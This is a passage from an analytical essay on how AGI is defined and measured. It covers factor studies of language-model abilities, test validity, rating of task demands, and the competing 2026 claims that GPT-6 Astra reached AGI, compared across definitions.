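Even with more data, researchers would still have to choose the tasks. Long-term memory matters a great deal for running a six-month building project but hardly at all for answering one-off customer questions, so the weights would depend on the mix of tasks. If researchers chose the mix by how much people pay for each kind of work, they would turn a cognitive definition into an economic one. Burnell and colleagues keep the two separate by leaving predictions of economic impact to tests of whole systems in real use. They expect cognitive tests to help explain why a system fails.

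There is also some evidence that tests made for people don't always predict what models do. Reynolds cites a study by Jung and others in which models ranked differently on human psychological questionnaires than they did by their behaviour on corresponding tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings were opposite. Those questionnaires measure attitudes, not abilities, so the result may not carry over to mathematics or memory, but it does show the need to check whether a human test predicts a model's behaviour.

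The weights would matter less if all the abilities rose and fell together, since almost any weighting would then rank systems in the same order. Reynolds reports that Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that a single component accounted for 92% of the variation in four benchmark scores among models from 2023 and 2024, so those scores mostly rose and fell together. The component's share fell to 64% once models that reason at length before answering arrived. The analysis covers only four benchmarks, and Krakauer calls it preliminary, but if the trend is real, the choice of weights matters more for recent models than for older ones.

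Evidence for a minimum score in each domain would be easier to collect than evidence for exact weights. Researchers could run the same model with and without a working long-term memory and count the ordinary tasks it can no longer finish. If it loses many, they would have a good reason to require any system called general to have some long-term memory, without deciding whether memory counts for 10% or 15% of intelligence.

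### One number or a profile

A single number is easy to remember and to compare from year to year. Forecasters can also extrapolate it to a date more readily than they can ten separate results. Publishing the weights makes the assumptions behind the total visible. Anyone who looks at ten bars on a chart and concludes that a system is about halfway to AGI has also weighted them, but nobody else can see how. For this reason, the OECD handbook says a lack of objective weights isn't enough to reject an index, as long as its makers explain their choices and test how much the result depends on them.

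If domain scores are combined into one number, an arithmetic mean has the practical advantage that it can be split into a contribution from each domain, which a geometric mean can't. For example, of the 43 points GPT-5 lacked, exactly 10 were for storing memories. Anand stresses the same advantage for measures of human development.

Very different systems can have the same total score, so a single number can hide serious weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues say they provide their total for convenience, warn that it "could be misleading", and recommend publishing the score for each domain with it. They give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero for storing memories, and say a form of amnesia would severely limit it. Such a system would need full marks in the other nine domains. A system that scored 90% in all ten domains would have the same total but no serious weakness.

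In the profiles of Burnell and colleagues, a high score on one faculty can't make up for a score below the human median on another. This avoids the problem of choosing weights, but it discards information if people treat the profile as a pass-or-fail verdict. A system at the 99th percentile on nine faculties and the 45th on the tenth falls into the same category as one at the 45th percentile on all ten, even though their full profiles are different.

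A profile can hide changes just as a total can, because each domain score is itself an average. Reynolds gives the example of a system that gets better at 50 of a test's 100 questions and worse at the other 50 by the same amount, which leaves its average unchanged. Zhang and others found a similar effect when they added irrelevant material to benchmark questions. In a typical comparison, the overall score changed by less than one percentage point, while scores on individual questions changed by nearly seven points on average. Someone who needs a system for a particular job may therefore have to look at its results on individual questions, which neither a total nor a ten-part profile shows.

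## Whether human ability categories fit machines

Total scores and ability profiles both depend on the assumption that a test made for people measures the same ability in a machine. In people, a short test can measure a broad ability because people who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same inference when they use pattern puzzles to measure a system's reasoning, but a machine's abilities come from training, which can improve one ability without improving related ones.

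### What a test score stands for

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability its makers say it measures. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, illustrates this with mathematics benchmarks. If two benchmarks both measure mathematical ability, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other (convergent validity). Scores on the two should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on geography trivia (discriminant validity). If they don't, the benchmarks may only measure how good a model is at benchmarks, and there is no evidence for a separate mathematical ability.

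A test has measurement invariance across two groups if it measures the same thing in both. Repeating digits backwards shows why this matters when comparing people with language models. A person hears the digits once and has to hold them in mind, so a perfect score on eight digits is evidence of a good working memory. A language model usually still has the whole list in its context while it answers, so the same score is almost no evidence of a good working memory.

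In a simple factor model, the expected score on a test is a + b × ability, and invariance requires a and b to be the same in both groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people's scores follow 20 + 10 × ability, while the scores of some type of AI model follow 60 + 4 × ability. If a person and a model both score 60, the person's ability is 4 and the model's is 0. If both score 100, the person's ability is 8 and the model's is 10. A percentile that ranks the model's score among people's scores would therefore overstate the model's ability at 60 and understate it at 100.

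Researchers have used factor analysis of models' test results to look for the structure of AI abilities. These analyses include no human scores, so they can't show whether the tests measure the same abilities in people and machines, but they can show whether models' results group into the human categories.

### Factor studies of AI models

Ryan Burnell, who later led DeepMind's cognitive framework, began this line of work with *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023). The paper analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks from a public benchmark collection. Most pairs of tasks were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.56. Three factors, which the researchers named comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word), accounted for 82% of the variance.

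Burnell also labelled each task with the human ability it seemed to test, and these labels only partly matched the factors. The mathematics tasks fell under the reasoning factor, as one would expect. But two tasks labelled as deductive reasoning were only weakly related to that factor, and one of the tasks most closely related to it, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, was labelled as knowledge. The language-modelling factor has no obvious human counterpart. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling, with correlations of 0.44 and −0.50. The three-factor model fitted the data poorly by psychologists' usual standards, which isn't surprising with 29 language models, but a second statistical method found much the same factors.

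Ilić and Gignac (2023) tested CHC theory more directly in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They sorted 12 tests into four CHC abilities (fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge) and checked whether the results of 591 language models fell into the same four groups. The results did not, and the four-ability statistical model produced negative variances, which are impossible. A statistical model that did fit had a general factor, which accounted for 66% of the variance, and one smaller factor that combined specialised knowledge with reading and writing.

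The human categories could still fit machines despite this. Knowledge and reading are hard to separate in people too, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.91 in the studies that Ilić and Gignac cite. They also acknowledge that their tests of fluid reasoning were doubtful. Two were school mathematics, and the third, HellaSwag, asks which sentence best continues a short passage. HellaSwag scores correlated at 0.95 with a reading comprehension test but at only 0.45 with one of the mathematics tests, which was supposed to measure the same ability as HellaSwag. Burnell and colleagues had labelled HellaSwag as knowledge in their 2023 study, and researchers are unlikely to find a human ability in the results if they can't agree on which tests measure it.

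Later studies have mostly confirmed the general factor. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found that one component accounted for 75% of the variance across eight Danish-language tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found the same figure for 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. It presents this as a flaw in the benchmarks, because ten tests that all measure one thing cover too little of what a model can do.

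David Krakauer looked for more specialised abilities underneath the general factor in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Krakauer removed the main component from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. The paper interprets this as a sign that the general factor hides specialised abilities. Most of that average comes from the arithmetic, however. When five tests contribute almost equally to a component, removing it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to roughly zero, so a high remainder on one test forces low ones elsewhere. If the remainders are about equally spread out, their average correlation has to be close to

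−1 / (5 − 1) = −0.25

whatever the models are like. It is more informative to see which pairs stayed positive. Competition mathematics went with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic went with short programming tasks (0.53). Someone working from a human list would probably have put the two kinds of mathematics together.

Many public models are modified versions of a few base models, so a good base can raise all their scores at once. The other studies mostly leave this problem open. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) controls for the base model, using over 1,500 models and six benchmarks. It finds three factors in a causal order, with general problem solving improving instruction following, which improves mathematical reasoning.

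Jin and colleagues then tested part of this chain by training three models on roughly 500 examples of following instructions. The models' scores on hard mathematics problems rose. They suggest that some reported gains in mathematics may come from better instruction following. That would be a failure of construct validity, because a model could score higher on a mathematics test without getting better at mathematics.

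Their method assumes that each benchmark reflects the underlying abilities in the same way for every base model, which is a form of invariance. When they increased the number of base models from four to six, the second and third factors stayed the same, but the first changed from general reasoning to a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following. Since adding two language models can change a factor's meaning, it would be rash to assume that the meaning carries over from people to machines.

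### What a general factor could reflect

Suppose that two tests have nothing in common except that larger models do better on both, and that each test correlates with model size at 0.7. The tests will then correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, about as strongly as mental tests do in people. A factor analysis would find a general factor, and that factor would be size. The same could happen with anything else that raises many scores together, such as a later release date or shared training text. Researchers have checked some of these explanations:

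| Possible source of the general factor | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Kearns removed what size alone predicts from the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks | Average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48 |
| Release date | *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* removed the trend over time | Main component's share fell from 90% to 77% |
| Near-copies of the same model | Ilić and Gignac compared samples of 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, each stricter about duplicates | Similar results in all three |
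| Long, very reliable tests | Ilić and Gignac looked at only their six shortest tests | Average correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.73 for all 12 |

Size, date and test length each explain part of the factor, but none explains most of it. Their contributions also overlap, since newer models tend to differ from older ones in several ways, so they can't be added together. Shared training data is the hardest explanation to check, and Ilić and Gignac could not get training details for enough of their models to test it.

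Kearns nevertheless argues that the dominant factor in such studies looks like a stand-in for size. In a standard analysis of the 19 tasks, one factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance. Kearns then built a statistical model that included size and used S-shaped curves, so that scores could level off at the top and bottom. This model produced two large factors instead of one, with 41% and 36%. Leaving size out but keeping the curves gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. The single dominant factor therefore seems to have come mainly from assuming a straight-line relationship between ability and score.

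Even a strong link between model size and measured general ability would not show that general ability is an illusion. Developers may produce general ability by training larger models on more data, in which case size is its cause rather than a rival explanation.

Across the models Ilić and Gignac tested, the average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. Squaring these correlations shows that one test accounts for about 53% of the variance in another for models, but 20% to 25% for people. A short text-based test may therefore predict a model's other text-based scores better than a short test predicts a person's other scores.

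This only works for the abilities that researchers have tested. Ilić and Gignac did not test vision, short-term memory or speed. Factor analysis also misses any ability on which scores don't vary, as it does with people. If every model in a sample scored zero for storing long-term memories, the general factor could still be very strong. The samples are also dated, consisting mostly of models released before 2026, and the largest ones leave out the leading commercial models.

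### Intelligence or achievement

A general factor shows that some models do better than others on many tests, but not why. In a 2024 paper that Ilić and Gignac build on, Gignac and Szodorai define artificial intelligence as a system's maximum ability to complete standardised tasks that are new to it and have objectively correct answers. They call it artificial achievement when a system succeeds because its training prepared it for the tasks. They argue that language models have shown more evidence of achievement than of intelligence.

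This is close to Chollet's objection to measuring skill, but Gignac and Szodorai still measure intelligence by task performance and do not consider how efficiently a system learned.

Whether a task is new to a system depends on its training, which outsiders rarely know in detail. In 2011, after IBM's Watson beat two *Jeopardy!* champions, the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed testing machines on new IQ tests written by experts on human intelligence. In the easier version of his challenge, a machine's makers could add data and algorithms to suit the tests, while in the harder version the machine had to use what it already had. Ilić and Gignac think language models have to some extent met the harder version, because developers know they shouldn't train on benchmarks. That seems generous, since public test questions easily get into training data.

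The distinction between intelligence and achievement is also awkward for anyone who uses human psychology as the standard. If only performance on new tasks counted as intelligence, much of the 30% of the AGI Score that comes from knowledge, literacy and mathematics would measure achievement instead, in people as well as in machines.

Gignac and Szodorai also propose that AGI should mean the positive correlations between a system's abilities, however high or low its scores. Most people use the term for a level of ability, usually the human level, but psychologists find general intelligence among people at every level. By Gignac and Szodorai's definition, a group of mediocre models could be evidence of AGI, but no developer could announce that one particular system had reached it, because the correlations are a property of a group. Ilić and Gignac call their own result "artificial general ability"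 rather than AGI, partly because they had no spatial tests.

### Rating the demands of tasks

Factor analysis starts from whichever systems and tests are available, and changing either can change the factors. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the tasks instead. It fixes a set of basic capabilities in advance and rates how much of each one a question demands. A question might need a lot of specialised knowledge but hardly any reasoning, for example. A system's results on many rated questions then show what level of each demand it can handle.

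Item response theory, the branch of test theory that Kearns draws on, gives a simple version of how such ratings can produce predictions. The probability of a correct answer is

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−k × (ability − demand)))

Here c is the chance of guessing correctly, and k sets how sharply success falls as the demand rises. If k is 2 and each question has four options (so c is 0.25), a system with a reasoning ability of 3 has a 91% chance of answering correctly when the question demands level 2, 63% at level 3 and 34% at level 4. If it fails most of the level 2 questions, the cause is probably something other than reasoning, such as missing knowledge.

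Rating thousands of questions by hand would take too long, so Zhou and colleagues had language models apply written rubrics. The models made 16,108 ratings for each kind of demand. People checked the ratings by comparing raters and by the Delphi method, in which experts revise their judgements over several rounds. The researchers then trained programs to predict from the ratings whether a system would succeed. They report that the predictions hold up across varied tasks and expect them to improve as the models that rate and grade get better. The work has since appeared in *Nature*. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by one of the institutions involved, stresses that the method can predict performance on new tasks and link failures to particular weaknesses.

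In *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a co-author introduces the method with the puzzle of why a system that handles advanced mathematics struggles with a game of Pokémon. An ordinary average score doesn't explain this. Rating the demands of each task might, because the game may require something that the mathematics doesn't, however easy it looks to people. These ratings also stay the same when a new model comes out, whereas a percentile changes with the comparison group.

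Someone still has to choose the capabilities, and the method assumes that the same ones apply to people, animals and machines. The team's *ADELE technical blog* argues that a moderate number of basic capabilities may underlie cognitive tasks for all three. If that is wrong, raters could give a question a low demand rating because it looks easy to them, even though it is hard for a machine for reasons that none of the scales covers. Poor predictions would reveal the mistake, which is an advantage over a list of abilities that nobody tests against results.

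### Minds built differently

A list based on human psychology could also be unfair to a machine by requiring something only people need. In the DeepMind framework, Burnell and colleagues write that some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to artificial systems, and that such systems will probably have cognitive processes that people lack.

The problem is clearest for teams of AI agents. One agent might plan, another search for information and a third check the results, while all of them write to a shared file. No agent has the full list of abilities, and it is hard to say what the team's attention or working memory would be. The team might still organise a six-month building project, just as a company can design an aircraft that no employee could design alone. Testers could treat the team as one system, as the DeepMind protocol allows, but they would then have to decide whether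 to compare a thousand agents with one adult or with a large office.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* suggests giving up the single scale. It argues that language models increasingly rely on tools for their reasoning and are turning into "a society of minds". Krakauer would rather ask how many dimensions a system's abilities have. Animals, people and machines could then each be competent in different regions of the same space.

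Tests designed for people can also overstate machines' abilities, because the designers had no reason to check for faults that people don't have. A child who can solve a problem about Anna's apples can solve the same problem about Ben's. But Kearns cites studies in which changing the names in arithmetic problems, or paraphrasing a question, drastically shifted models' scores. Lists of human abilities don't include this kind of stability, since people almost always have it.

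Supporters of a human standard reply that people are the only known example of general intelligence, so any other list of abilities would be guesswork. They add that without a list, a developer could excuse every failure by saying that the machine is intelligent in its own way. This is a good reason to start with human abilities, but a single example can show only that a set of abilities is enough for general intelligence. Without other examples to compare, we can't tell whether every ability in the set is necessary.

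The list is therefore more useful as a set of predictions than as a set of requirements, and Burnell and colleagues treat their ten faculties as predictions. If a system with a serious weakness in attention could still do every task most people can do, researchers would have a reason to take attention off the list. If the system kept failing at the same kinds of task, the case for including attention in a list for machines would be stronger than it is now.

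### Whether the scores predict real work

According to the research that Krakauer reviews, g, the general factor in human mental test scores, strongly predicts people's job performance, education and health. The studies of AI models support only the narrower claim that scores on some tests predict scores on others.

For each of 19 tasks, Kearns estimated models' capabilities from the other 18 and used the weaker four-fifths of the scores to predict the best fifth. The average squared error was 1.16 with Kearns's own method, 1.47 with an established alternative and 3.56 with model size alone. The difference between the first two methods was not statistically significant, but both predicted much better than size, so test results contain information that a model's size doesn't. However, all 19 tasks used multiple-choice questions, which are unlike the work in most jobs.

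The link between cognitive abilities and job performance in humans may not hold for AI systems either, because an AI system can lack basic abilities that nearly all job applicants have. To find out, researchers would need the same kind of data they would need to weight the AGI Score. For the link to hold, the systems' cognitive profiles would have to predict success on jobs that the researchers had not used to fit their model, and predict it better than a simple predictor such as release date.

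In the meantime, Burnell and colleagues advise anyone planning to deploy a system to test it on the actual work rather than rely on cognitive tests.

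## How different definitions judged the same systems in 2026

Several prominent people declared in 2026 that AGI had arrived, while others disagreed based on the same test results. Much of the dispute was about definitions, but applying most of the definitions also required evidence about GPT-6 Astra that nobody had published.

### Who said AGI had arrived

In February 2026, months before Astra's release, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that language models already have general intelligence at a human level. They think critics hold machines to standards that no person meets. A physicist who makes mistakes and speaks no Mandarin is still generally intelligent, so a machine doesn't have to be perfect or master every field either. They also think it doesn't have to resemble a human mind.

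This argument works well against a definition of AGI that requires perfection, but less well against one that requires long-term memory, which nearly everyone has and GPT-5 lacked on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas dates AGI even earlier. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser after Astra came out. Predicting the next word is a single task, but a model can't do it well without learning grammar and a lot about the world. He therefore suspects that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. In people, language is more separate from other abilities, since someone with brain damage can lose the ability to speak and still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning. If he is right, Astra's results have no bearing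 on whether AGI has arrived.

Greg Brockman's claim was vaguer than "Welcome to the AGI era" suggests. He told reporters "I think it might be about this model" when discussing the arrival of AGI, according to Slashdot's *'Welcome to the AGI Era,' OpenAI Says As GPT-6 Astra Debuts* (2026). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that the term no longer had any connection to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a spiritual concept tied to the company's mission, according to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

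Brockman went further in Thompson's (2026) *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, published the next day. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said. But he also said in the interview that the model to cross most people's threshold might be Astra, the model before it or the one after it, according to 卜's *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”*.

Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman's words as a claim about history. The first smartphone began the smartphone era without having every feature of today's phones, and Brockman may mean that Astra will look like that in retrospect. This seems the best reading, but it makes the claim very hard to test, because no result from September 2026 could refute a statement about how people will later see that month.

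Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said more bluntly that AGI had arrived. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reported his statement on 8 September and noted that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. Huang had already made such a declaration earlier that year, citing the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Popularity may show that a product is useful, but it is not evidence of AGI under any of the main definitions.

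Neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a threshold, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out.

### What the critics disputed

Astra's most cited result was its score on ARC-AGI-3, which was 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, doesn't treat even a perfect score as proof of AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently, and uses its benchmarks to measure the "residual gap" between that ability and current AI.

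A test like *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is better at ruling AGI out than at confirming it. As long as people can solve every game in it and machines can't, machines clearly lack some ability that people have. Machines that solve the games may still lack other abilities. The games deliberately avoid language and outside knowledge, so they can't show how quickly a system would learn bookkeeping or Portuguese.

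The result is still strong evidence on the narrower point, since Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. With the standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum, while the cost of the run fell from about $48,000 to $26,000. The extra reasoning lowered the total cost by producing better plans and fewer moves. However, these savings are within a game, and Chollet's definition of intelligence also takes into account the experience a system had beforehand. Astra had far more of that than any human player. The designers try to make prior experience irrelevant by using only basic ideas that everyone has, such as what an object is.

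Gary Marcus accepted that Astra was probably a real advance. He had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and Astra had built them, writing down each game's mechanics as logical rules in a shorthand it made up. He wanted to know how robust this ability is. He expected Astra to do best where a computer can check the answer, and to have a lot of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

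Marcus proposed a different test, the ten tasks from a bet he made with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, at the end of 2024. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing 10,000 lines of code without a bug, learning the basics of almost any video game within hours, and translating mathematicians' proofs into a form that software can verify. According to the AGI Society, Marcus and Brundage would take success on eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality. On the day of Astra's release, Marcus knew of no AI that had done any of them.

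Astra has at least come close to completing two of the tasks. It learned the ARC games quickly, and it formalised and checked a long proof for OpenAI. But the tasks cover almost any game and arbitrary proofs, which is much more than one benchmark and one proof.

The pass mark for the Marcus–Brundage test is also far above the level of an ordinary person. Three of the ten tasks are to produce a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay and a Nobel-calibre discovery. A system must pass eight tasks, so it must do at least one of these three. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that a system falls short of a well-educated adult. The test is more useful as a list of things that current systems might be expected to do but don't.

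Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first point is a weak objection to calling a system human-level, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do would pass most definitions of AGI. The important question is what he can do that Astra can't, and a creative spark is hard to test for.

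### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September, the AGI Society, an association of researchers that runs the field's conference and journal, published a comparison of Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. In that game, a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The Society concluded that there is no generally accepted test for AGI.

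Most of Astra's published scores were on benchmarks that AI researchers use to compare models. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (research-level mathematics), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields, with tools allowed). These scores are impressive, but the benchmarks' makers didn't design them to establish whether a system has general intelligence.

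There were often no current results for the tests proposed for identifying AGI. The Society had to rely on results from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by creating something that its designers can't explain from the way they built it. Other proposed tests involve making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, attending university as a robot student or holding ordinary jobs. A language model with no body can't take some of these tests, so whether they matter depends on whether AGI includes physical skills.

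The comparison also distinguishes what each system did. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. Crediting Astra with the discovery combines the abilities of two systems. That may be a fair way to judge what OpenAI can do, but it isn't evidence that either system is general.

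### The missing cognitive ratings

Astra appears to have no published rating on either of the two main cognitive lists. Hendrycks and colleagues' website has scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and Burnell and colleagues published their ten faculties without profiling any system. Fourati's results for four models from late 2025 are the nearest substitute, but they combine existing benchmarks and don't follow the ten-domain test.

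By a rough estimate, Astra's results in mathematics and on ARC-AGI-3 could add up to three points to GPT-5's AGI Score of 57%. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so solving research-level problems would add nothing. It lacked three of the ten points for reasoning, two for induction and one for adaptation. ARC-AGI-3 isn't the test for either, but if the abilities Astra showed there were enough to earn all three points and nothing else had changed, Astra's AGI Score would be 60%.

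Astra has surely improved in other ways too, perhaps in vision or in avoiding made-up facts, so 60% isn't an estimate of its score. But the calculation shows that its most celebrated results add little to a score on this scale, because the tests stop at roughly the level of a well-educated adult. Those results are beyond that level, in areas where GPT-5 had few points left to gain.

Whether Astra counts as AGI under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues would probably depend on long-term memory. 虎嗅网 observes that the notation Astra invents is gone when the task ends, so Astra can't build on it in the next one. This is partly due to the test, since ARC Prize's standard harness keeps a model's notes for only one game. Still, a model that stores nothing between sessions could not score above 90% under the definition, which is too low to count as AGI.

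On DeepMind's list of faculties, the ARC-AGI-3 result would be evidence about learning, problem solving and executive functions. It includes a human baseline, which most AI benchmarks lack. But one set of games can't establish a percentile for a whole faculty, and these games don't test social cognition.

### Evidence about paid work

The standard in OpenAI's charter should be easier to check, because companies were using Astra for real work soon after its release. But OpenAI gave no result for Astra on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional tasks, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%*. It did report 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, two tests of AI agents, but neither score can be converted into a share of economically valuable work.

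Reliability is a bigger obstacle than the headline scores suggest. 虎嗅网 reports that Astra could work alone on tasks of about 12 hours if a 50% success rate was acceptable, but on tasks of only 70 minutes if the required rate was 80%. One can extend this with a simple S-shaped curve, where t is the length of the task in minutes:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / 720)^k)

This gives a 50% chance of success at 720 minutes, whatever k is. For the chance to be 80% at 70 minutes, k has to be about 0.6. The curve then puts 95% reliability at tasks of around five minutes. That exact figure is unreliable because it is extrapolated from two data points. But it matters to employers that high reliability is limited to much shorter tasks, because few jobs tolerate failure half the time. A proper comparison would also need the same curve for human professionals, who also fail more than 5% of their 12-hour tasks.

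The same article describes a San Francisco shop that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without checking, and lost $62,000 in four months. The shop must have opened well before September, so Astra can't have caused most of those losses.

Some economists look at markets instead. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports their argument that explosive growth from AI should raise real interest rates (interest rates after inflation), because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and firms that expect high returns want to borrow more. Investors barely reacted to Huang's announcement, which is reasonable evidence that they don't expect explosive growth. But a system could match an educated adult in every cognitive domain without causing such growth.

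### The verdicts side by side

| Definition or test | What it asks | Evidence on Astra or its successors | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas | An open-ended range of tasks, at any level of skill | Language models could do this by 2023 | Met before Astra |
| Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks | Broad ability at a human level, with gaps allowed | Their case rests on earlier language models | Met before Astra |
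| Hendrycks and colleagues | Matching a well-educated adult in all ten domains | No score since GPT-5's 57% | Untested, probably not met |
| Burnell and colleagues | A comparison with a sample of adults on ten faculties | No profile | Untested, and no pass mark for AGI |
| Morris and colleagues ("Competent AGI") | The median skilled adult's level on most non-physical tasks | Scores on separate benchmarks, no overall rating | Untested |
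| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | No GDPval result; 41.4% on AutomationBench | Untested |
| ARC Prize | Learning any human skill as efficiently as a person | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | Untested beyond these games |
| Marcus–Brundage tasks | Success on eight of ten tasks | No successes known to Marcus on 3 September | Not met |
| Turing's imitation game | Passing for a person in conversation | Results from earlier GPT models only | Untested on Astra |

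Older models already met the two definitions that Astra meets, so its release changed neither verdict. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, hasn't changed the table much either. It reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the more favourable harness, according to ARC Prize, but a gain of 0.1 points is too small to show much.

### A procedure for comparing definitions

A table like this leaves open which row should count. Aguilera Briones designed a procedure to help governments and other outsiders decide whether a definition is fit to be a public standard. After sorting definitions into families by what they count as the achievement, he rates a leading example of each family as low, partial or high on five criteria:

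- **Testability:** whether competent people would agree on the outcome of a test
- **Generality:** whether the definition requires breadth that nobody can adjust after seeing the results
- **Autonomy:** whether it is clear about the need for a system to set its own goals
- **Comparison:** whether it specifies who or what to compare the system with
- **Stability:** whether the same rule gives comparable results over time

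These are his ratings:

| Family (leading example) | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance (a generic "better than people at many tasks") | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels (Morris and colleagues) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
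| Human ability tests (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Skill learning (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

A definition gets credit on autonomy for stating its position clearly, whichever position it takes. The ratings aren't added up, because a total would hide the differences the procedure is meant to show. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rule. Brockman's announcement would do badly in this audit because an officer of the company that built Astra also judged it, and there was no rule to appeal to.

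The weakest family of definitions most easily supports a claim that AGI has arrived, because someone who says that a system beats people at many tasks can pick the tasks after seeing the results. This is the paper's most useful finding, and it doesn't depend much on the exact ratings.

Some of those ratings are generous. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues scores high on testability because it draws on a century of human test construction. But many of its tasks are new, and nobody has reported how well two graders agree. It scores high on comparison because it uses the well-educated adult as its standard, although its pass marks range from an average adult's speed to competition mathematics. Aguilera Briones concedes that a test valid for people may measure something else in a machine.

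More seriously, he chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and gave all 25 ratings himself. He published decision rules so that others could repeat the exercise, but he reports no trial in which anyone did. Two people who assigned the three levels at random would agree on about eight of the 25 ratings, so raters in a convincing trial would have to agree on many more. His conclusion held when he regrouped the definitions, but he admits that this proves little, because both groupings were his own and both kept the same basic contrast between what a system produces and the capacity behind it.

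Some of his evidence is also already outdated. Under the skill-learning definitions, the claim that AGI had arrived failed partly because the best entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition solved only 24% of the private puzzles. The 2026 winner solved 91.25%, according to ARC Prize. That part of the verdict needs to be redone, but the ratings of the definitions themselves can stand because they don't depend on how well any system performs.

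### Disagreements about facts and about standards

Asking each side to predict the result of a specific test can separate the two kinds of disagreement. If both sides predict the same result but still disagree about AGI, their disagreement is about the standard.

Agüera y Arcas and Hendrycks would probably make the same predictions about GPT-4, whose weaknesses are well known, so further tests of it would not resolve their disagreement. The argument over Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores is similar. Both scores are public and undisputed, but people disagree about whether software that preserves a model's reasoning is part of the system.

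Marcus and Brockman also disagree about the facts. Marcus expects Astra's skill at modelling games to break down in messier settings, and Brockman seems to expect much less of that. Testers could settle this by giving Astra varied real tasks it hadn't seen before. The economic dispute is partly about facts and partly about definitions. Nobody has measured how much paid work Astra can do, and even with a good measurement, people would still have to agree on what counts as "most" of it.

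Huxiu (虎嗅网) argues that the disagreement over whether AGI has arrived proves that it hasn't, because people would stop arguing if a system had really reached it. This follows only if everyone uses the same definition. Since several are in use, people can keep disagreeing about a system of almost any ability.

Those who claim AGI has arrived have a better argument, which Aguilera Briones takes seriously. They say that if a system can handle the bulk of an educated adult's job, it is perverse to refuse to call it AGI because its memory works differently. This is an argument for preferring one definition to another, so it has to rest on what the definition is for, and better evidence about the system can't settle it.

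For at least one definition, a tester could easily get the missing fact by giving Astra only the memory-storage tests from Hendrycks and colleagues' battery. If Astra remembered nothing, it would not be AGI by their standard. Agüera y Arcas could accept that result and still hold his view.

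## How the choice of definition changes forecasts

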